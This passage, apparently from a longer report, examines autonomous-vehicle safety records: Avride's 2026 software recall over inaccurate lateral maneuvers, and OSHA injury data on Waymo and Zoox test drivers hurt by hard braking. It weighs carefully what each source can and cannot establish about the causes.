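Avride then recalled its software. The company's report is dated August 19, 2026, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026). The recall covered 223 vehicles, and the remedy was a software update by the end of August.

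NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* reports 21 incidents and attributes the defect to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the software may carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". The report identifies a fault in how the cars moved sideways, but it does not name a learned following model, a perception error or a driving rule. "Constraints" could refer to a rule or to the limits of a learned component.

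A fault in sideways movement does not explain why some cars failed to slow for a stopped vehicle ahead. The Avride crashes show that this hazard exists on public roads, but they do not establish its cause or a crash rate. Avride told reporters that incidents had become rarer relative to the distance driven, but the number of crashes alone cannot confirm that.

### Injuries from hard braking

Braking too hard also endangers vehicles behind, as in the earlier example with a truck. NHTSA has investigated the robotaxi companies Cruise and Zoox over hard braking, and Tesla over unexpected braking. A report that a car braked without need establishes the hazard, but investigators still have to find out whether the car detected something that was not there, misjudged a real object or followed an overly cautious rule.

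Workplace-safety records show that sudden braking can also injure people inside the vehicle. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) summarises an analysis by the news site TechCrunch of data employers sent to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Test drivers for Waymo and Zoox suffered whiplash and sprains in 2024 and 2025. Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days.

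The causes appear to differ between cases. Some Zoox drivers said the car braked for road debris that did not exist, which would be a perception error if their accounts are right. In other cases, the car stopped because its automated system had shut down in response to an internal problem. Stopping this way is a built-in safety response, so a protective measure may have caused the injury in those cases. In at least two of the Waymo cases, the car braked for no clear reason. Mogg suggests it may have wrongly perceived an obstacle, but the cause remains unknown.

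None of these accounts identifies a learned following model as the cause. Both companies replied that the injuries should be considered alongside the millions of miles their test fleets had driven, and Zoox added that hard braking is sometimes necessary. To determine how often it was necessary, investigators would need more than an injury count. They would need the sensor data from each event and a simulation of what would have happened if the car had braked more gently.
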